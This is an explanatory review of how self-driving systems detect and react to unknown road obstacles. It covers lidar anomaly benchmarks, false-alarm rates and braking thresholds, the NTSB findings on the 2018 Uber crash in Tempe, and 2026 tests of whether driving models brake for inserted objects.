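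The same number of false points can also cause very different numbers of false alarms. Grouping turns 2,000 false points into one false obstacle if they form a single patch of hedge, but into 100 false obstacles if they form 100 separate groups of 20.

Nekrasov and colleagues report both kinds of score on STU, which has real objects on roads, such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. Most objects average fewer than 50 points in a scan of about 100,000. Large unknown objects are often misclassified as pedestrians or vehicles.

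The Neural Distribution Prior (NDP) has the highest point-level AP on STU (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*). NDP trains on artificial obstacles. It takes a patch of road in a real scan, raises some of its points in a smooth random pattern and labels the resulting bump "unknown". Because roads and buildings supply far more points than bicycles, NDP also uses a learned weight to adjust each point's score according to the usual pattern of class scores.

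On the validation scenes, training with only the bumps as examples of unknown objects gave a point-level AP of 67.1%, compared with 2.1% when the only examples were unlabelled real things, such as bins and parking meters. The network seems to learn to detect anything that rises from the road when trained on randomly shaped bumps, but only a few specific shapes when trained on repeated street furniture.

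The next table compares methods on the STU test scenes. The precision figures follow from the published recall $R$ and F1 score, since $P=F_1R/(2R-F_1)$.

| Method | Point-level AP | Objects found | Precision on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw class score | 0.95% | 26.1% | 1.1% |
| Three networks combined | 5.2% | 16.8% | 7.6% |
| NDP | 61.3% | 25.6% | 40.2% |

NDP finds only a quarter of the obstacles, slightly fewer than the highest raw class score does, even though its point-level AP is about 65 times as high. AP alone therefore doesn't show how many obstacles a method finds. NDP's advantage is in false alarms, with about 1.5 false objects for every correct one instead of about 89. Some of the objects it misses may be partly detected, because a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5 and Li and colleagues acknowledge that NDP's outlines are imprecise.

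On the validation scenes, NDP found 50.5% of the objects, about twice the share it found on the test scenes. Li and colleagues compared design choices on the validation scenes, which may explain part of the gap.

### DriveOSS

DriveOSS, released in October 2026, adds bad weather and keeps the labels of known classes in the scenes with unknown objects. It has 52 real driving scenes with 12,661 lidar frames, recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. Nineteen scenes contain only known classes. The other 33, recorded in different places, also contain unknown objects such as ladders, office chairs, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. Yan and colleagues use 17 of these for validation and 16 for testing, and none for training.

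LIDO, introduced in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026), is the leading method on most measures. Without examples of unknown objects, it learns a typical feature vector for each known class and learns to give known points long feature vectors. At test time, a point gets a high anomaly score if its features match no class well, its class probabilities are evenly spread, or its feature vector is short.

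The table compares LIDO with the best-known alternatives on the test scenes. In DriveOSS, FPR95 is the share of *known* points that a method flags as unknown when its cut-off catches 95% of the unknown points. This is the reverse of the convention for box-level rejection. RbA gives a point a high score when the point doesn't match any known class. The last two columns show point-level IoU after the method applies a fixed cut-off.

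| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | IoU, unknown | Mean IoU, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.7% | 32.7% | 4.4% | 1.07% | 23.0% |
| P3Former with RbA | 89.8% | 45.9% | 3.5% | 0.51% | 8.4% |
| LCPS, lidar only, with entropy | 79.8% | 47.0% | 1.4% | 0.61% | 20.8% |
| Mask4Former3D with RbA | 67.9% | 100% | 12.6% | 0.32% | 9.6% |

LIDO's AUROC of 91.7% overstates its usefulness because unknown points are rare, at about 308 per frame in the test scenes. In an illustrative scan of 100,000 points with 300 on unknown objects, LIDO would flag about 285 points correctly and 32,600 falsely at the threshold used for FPR95, so less than 1% of the flagged points would be correct.

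The cut-off lowers LIDO's mean IoU on known classes in the same scenes from 41.0% to 23.0%. Cars fall from 68.2% to 38.8%, and traffic signs from 70.3% to 0.2%. These are all point-level scores, so they don't show how many ladders or chairs each method would flag as objects.

The overall figures are also a weaker measure of performance in bad weather than the dataset's variety suggests, because clear-weather scenes supply 77% of the unknown points in the test. Rain supplies 6% and snow 8%, from two scenes each.

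Yan and colleagues added a camera branch to Mask4Former3D, which raised its mean IoU on known classes from 35.0% to 48.4% in ordinary scenes. But in scenes with unknown objects, AUROC fell for all five anomaly scores they tried. They conclude that features suited to recognising known classes don't necessarily separate those classes from unknown objects.

The cut-off explains part of the poor results. Yan and colleagues chose it on the validation scenes to catch 95% of the unknown points, so a method has to flag even points it can barely distinguish from the road. A stricter cut-off would miss more unknown points but leave more cars and traffic signs correctly labelled. Mask4Former3D has to flag every known point to catch 95% of the unknown ones, even though its AP is the highest in the table. Its AP is high because some unknown points get very high scores, but others score very low.

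## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on an unknown object

A cut-off that accepts 95% of known objects is usual in research, but a car's camera supplies many boxes every second. On BDD100K's 10,000 validation images, the detector drew 20.6 boxes per image, and PLUM, the rejection check by Lee and colleagues, flagged 4.98% of them at that cut-off:

$$20.6 \times 0.0498 \approx 1.03 \text{ false alarms per image}$$

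At ten images per second, that makes about ten false alarms per second. The true number is somewhat lower, because a few of the boxes cover unknown objects.

A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms, but not enough. At 1%, PLUM flagged 0.93% of the boxes, or about two false alarms per second. To limit false alarms to one per hour, it could flag only one known box in about 740,000. PLUM ranks each box against a group of reference boxes of similar size and position. The largest group has 44,333 boxes, so the lowest value PLUM can give is 1 in 44,334. With the cut-off set there, boxes compared with the largest group would still cause about 15 false alarms per hour, and PLUM could never flag a box compared with a smaller group.

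Unknown objects are much rarer than these false alarms. At CODA's rate of about one unusual scene in a thousand, the 10,000 BDD100K images would contain about ten such scenes, compared with more than 10,000 false alarms.

### Waiting for more frames

A tracker links the boxes that cover the same object in successive images, so the car can wait to act until the check has flagged that object several times. If the check wrongly flags another car in 5% of images, and each error is independent of the last, the chance of three errors in a row is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000.

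The errors are not independent, because successive images show the same car from nearly the same angle in the same light. Suppose 4% of cars look unusual, perhaps because they are covered in snow, and the check flags these in 95% of images. It flags the other 96% of cars in 1.25% of images, so the overall rate is still 5%. The chance of three flags in a row is now

$$0.04 \times 0.95^3 + 0.96 \times 0.0125^3 \approx 3.4\%$$

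The three-image rule removes brief errors but leaves about two thirds of the false alarms. Misses also persist across images. A detector that misses a grey mattress on grey asphalt in one image will probably miss it in the next.

Waiting for a third image also adds a delay. At ten images per second, it arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time.

### Hazard alarms on dashcam videos

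Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, measured false alarms over time and per video clip. Their alarm uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, instead of a detector. CLIP compares each whole frame with a phrase describing a hazard and a phrase describing normal driving, and the alarm sounds if the hazard phrase matches better by a set margin. They wrote phrases for seven kinds of hazard, such as animals and road debris, and a general one for any hazard. They tested the alarm on about 200 hazard clips and on separate footage of normal driving.

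The last column of the table shows how much the periods without an alarm overlap with the periods without a hazard, where 1 is a perfect overlap.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Hazard clips with an alarm | Normal clips with no alarm | Overlap of quiet stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven kinds | 96% | 34% | 0.643 |
| Any of the seven kinds, or the general phrase | 99% | 34% | 0.539 |
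| The general phrase and at least one kind | 92% | 70% | 0.654 |

The first and third rules do about equally well over time, but twice as many normal clips have no false alarms under the third. Its false alarms are probably concentrated in fewer clips, which would not happen if errors in successive frames were independent. It still raises a false alarm in 30% of normal clips.

Greer and colleagues tuned the margins on labelled clips from the same collection, so the results may be better than they would be on new clips. The normal footage also came from other sources, so CLIP may partly be responding to differences between the cameras. Results were poor for road debris, where the alarm's overlap with the true hazard periods was 0.23, compared with 0.67 for low visibility. Greer and colleagues suggest that CLIP loses small objects when it shrinks the image. Using a differently worded pair of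 phrases for construction zones cut the combined score from 0.564 to 0.305.

The hazard clips come from COOOL, the dashcam benchmark by AlShami and colleagues. In its competition, entrants determine when the driver starts to react, identify which objects are hazards, and name them. The final score is the average accuracy over the three tasks. For the second task, the evaluator divides the number of correct choices by the number of hazards or the total number of choices, whichever is larger. An entrant who picks three objects when only one is a hazard therefore gets at most 1/3.

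Entrants receive boxes for the objects along with the videos, so COOOL tests whether a program can pick out the dangerous object, not whether a detector would detect it in the first place. The organisers' sample program picks the box closest to the centre of the image. *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which describes an approach to the competition, notes that the videos had no split into validation and test sets. Entrants could therefore tune their programs on the videos used to score them.

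### Distance, position and the cost of braking

About 91% of PLUM's false alarms are on boxes with an area smaller than 112 by 112 pixels. Larger boxes cause about 950 false alarms in the 10,000 images, or roughly one per second at ten images per second. A car that responded only to large boxes would have far fewer false alarms, but it would respond late to the many hazards that start out small because they are far away. More than 10,000 of COOOL's labels are on hazards smaller than 50 by 50 pixels.

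Measured distance is a better guide than box size, because it shows how long the car can afford to wait. With speed $v$, a delay $t$ before braking and a deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 100 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s², the stopping distance $d$ is about 57 metres. If a possible mattress lies 150 metres ahead, the car has more than three seconds to collect further images before it must brake. If the object is only 60 metres ahead, the car has to decide almost at once.

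The car can also ignore objects outside its path, such as a sofa on the pavement. This works well for objects that stay where they are. For a deer on the verge, the car has to predict whether the deer will enter its path.

How certain the car needs to be depends on what it does in response. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is real and in the way, $C_{\text{hit}}$ the cost of hitting it and $C_{\text{act}}$ the cost of responding for no reason. If the response always prevents the collision, it is worthwhile when

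$$p > \frac{C_{\text{act}}}{C_{\text{act}} + C_{\text{hit}}}$$

Suppose hitting the object carries a penalty of 100, an unnecessary emergency stop 20, and easing off the accelerator needlessly 1. The car then needs a separate alarm threshold for each response. It should slow gently once $p$, the probability that the object is a real hazard, exceeds 1%, but brake hard only above 17%.

Greer and colleagues warn that unnecessary braking can increase the risk of being hit from behind. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash described below. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, which suggests that such collisions are common, although these figures don't show how many followed needless braking. In another incident, the test car struck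 a bent bicycle-lane post that stuck out into its lane.

### How changing labels misled the car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software tracked her until the crash but misclassified her.

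The software labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown, and used the label to predict where the object would go. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An "other" object had no expected direction, so the software treated it as standing still and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that it was moving.

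| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, outside the path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Moving along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the path |
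| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in the path |

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right. The plan assumed she was standing still, but she was walking towards that side. By 1.2 seconds, it was too late to steer around her.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay was supposed to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its safety culture, so the software was only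 part of the cause.

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Under these limits, a full stop from 45 mph (72 km/h) takes about 42 metres, so the software needed a correct forecast in time to begin braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. At that point, it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, although pedestrians were a known class and she was therefore not an unknown object in the usual sense. Most of the time it assigned her to another class, and at other times it flagged her as "other", which didn't help because it treated unknown objects as stationary. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians away from a crossing no expected direction either, and could forecast that they would cross only if it labelled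 them as pedestrians continuously.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This lets the car estimate the speed and direction of an object it can't classify. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a person covers 5.9 metres in 4.2 seconds, which is more than the width of one of the road's through lanes (4.1 metres). Even a simple forecast that the pedestrian would keep moving in the same direction would therefore have been far better than one that assumed she would stay still.

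Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it couldn't prevent a collision. Uber reported that, in a simulation using the sensor data from the crash, the new software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber said that false alarms had not increased, but this is weak evidence about faster roads because by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop.

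### Recalls and investigations in 2026

Automated cars still have trouble with unusual obstacles and road layouts. In May 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into cars using Avride's software after 16 crashes, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Some of the cars had hit stationary objects that partly blocked their lane, although every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride said that incidents per mile driven had fallen. In August, it recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes or merge without giving way to other vehicles. That fault doesn't explain the collisions with stationary objects, which may happen because a car ignores the object, mislabels it or plans a bad route around it.

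Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). There, a car has to understand that the cones and barriers together mean the road is closed, as well as avoid hitting them.

### Whether newer driving models brake

Many newer driving systems turn camera images into a planned path for the car without passing boxes and labels to a separate planner. They include vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on networks trained on images and text, and world-action models (WAMs), which build on video generators. Such a model may detect an obstacle and still not brake for it, so a test has to examine the plan.

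In *ReactBench-AD*, published in November 2026, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues tested whether a car's planned path changes when an object is added in its way. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into each of 4,273 real driving scenes from the NAVSIM and PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles datasets. They placed the object where the car would arrive 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, at speeds of 5 to 40 km/h. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow differ from the original images, so any change in the plan must come from the object. An ordinary detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so they are easy to see.

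The researchers scored two plans against the inserted object, one made from the original images and one from the edited images. The gain is the share of safe plans from the edited images minus the share from the original images. If 5% of the original plans happen to be safe and 15% of the new ones are, the gain is 10 percentage points. In the NAVSIM scenes, a safe plan must avoid an at-fault collision and stay on drivable ground. The table shows the NAVSIM gains with two seconds' notice.

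| Model | Type | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | VLA | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | VLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | VLA | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | WAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | WAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The two Alpamayo models did best, even though the NAVSIM images differ from their training images. On the other dataset, which is closer to their training data, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.7 points for a standing pedestrian, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Excluding the cases where even hard braking couldn't prevent a collision barely changed the gains.

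The Alpamayo models also write out their reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian was in the way, the text usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but most plans didn't brake enough, so the main failure was in turning the reasoning into action. With stationary cars, the models also had trouble with recognition. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%.

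Ordinary training may weaken the reactions. The three released versions of ReCogDrive come from successive stages of training. Over these stages, its score on normal driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its gain for stationary cars at speeds below 20 km/h fell from 10.4 points to 3.3. Emergencies are rare in the training data, so a model can improve its score without learning to handle them.

Theodoridis and colleagues then taught ReCogDrive to brake. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of a model's own attempts, had little to work with because the model almost never produced a safe plan. They instead made target plans that follow the original route but stop one metre before the object. With $v_0$ for the initial speed and $\Delta s$ for the distance to the stopping point, the target deceleration is

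$$a = \min\left(\frac{v_0^2}{2\,\Delta s},\ 8\ \text{m/s}^2\right)$$

A car travelling at 10 m/s should brake at 5 m/s² to stop within 10 metres, one metre short of a pedestrian 11 metres ahead. A third of the training examples had an object pasted into the car's path, a third had one pasted beside the path, and a third were unedited. The examples with objects beside the path kept the model from learning to brake for anything that looked pasted in. Training lasted 276 steps and changed only the part of the model that produces the plan.

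Averaged over all objects and warning times, the gain rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the score on normal driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also rarely braked unnecessarily, as its planned distance in the original scenes was at least 20% shorter than before in only 0.9% of cases.

The training also helped with objects it hadn't included. For standing animals in the car's path, the gain rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In another test, the model received 308 unedited scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, along with a speed at which the car would hit it. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, so the model wasn't merely reacting to signs of image editing.

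This is encouraging for unknown objects because a car needs only a few emergency manoeuvres, however many kinds of object might require them. But the main test uses pedestrians and cars, so it measures whether models react to familiar obstacles. The animals were new to the braking exercise, though the underlying network had probably learned about animals from other images. ReactBench-AD also scores a single plan per scene, so it doesn't show whether a model would brake harder a moment later.

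### Predicting when a detector misses someone

An alarm that flags unfamiliar-looking boxes can't help when the detector draws no box. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a separate monitor, KGFP, trained to predict from the whole image whether a detector has missed a person.

KGFP compares the internal features of a YOLO detector with those of DINO, a general image network trained without labels. It converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. The training images are general photographs from COCO, labelled "unsafe" if the detector missed at least one person and "safe" otherwise. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones, so a large angle triggers an alarm.

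Without the KGFP monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the COCO test photographs. The monitor rejected images it classified as unsafe, with its threshold set to reject 5% of safe images. In the remaining images, the detector found 84.5% of the people. The detector didn't improve, so a car would still have to respond to the rejected images, for example by slowing down or relying on lidar.

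Three methods that measure how unfamiliar an image looks were barely better than guessing at separating safe from unsafe images, with AUROCs of 52% to 54%, compared with 92.9% for KGFP. A detector can miss a partly hidden person in an ordinary scene and still find everyone in an unfamiliar one. KGFP had the advantage of training on examples of missed people, while the other methods learned only from safe images.

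The benefit was smaller in photographs with rain, snow or fog, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The experiments don't show that KGFP works on road scenes or for objects other than people. Training it to predict missed mattresses would require images with labelled mattresses, which developers lack. At ten images per second, rejecting 5% of safe images would also cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. The monitor doesn't show where in the image the missed person might be.
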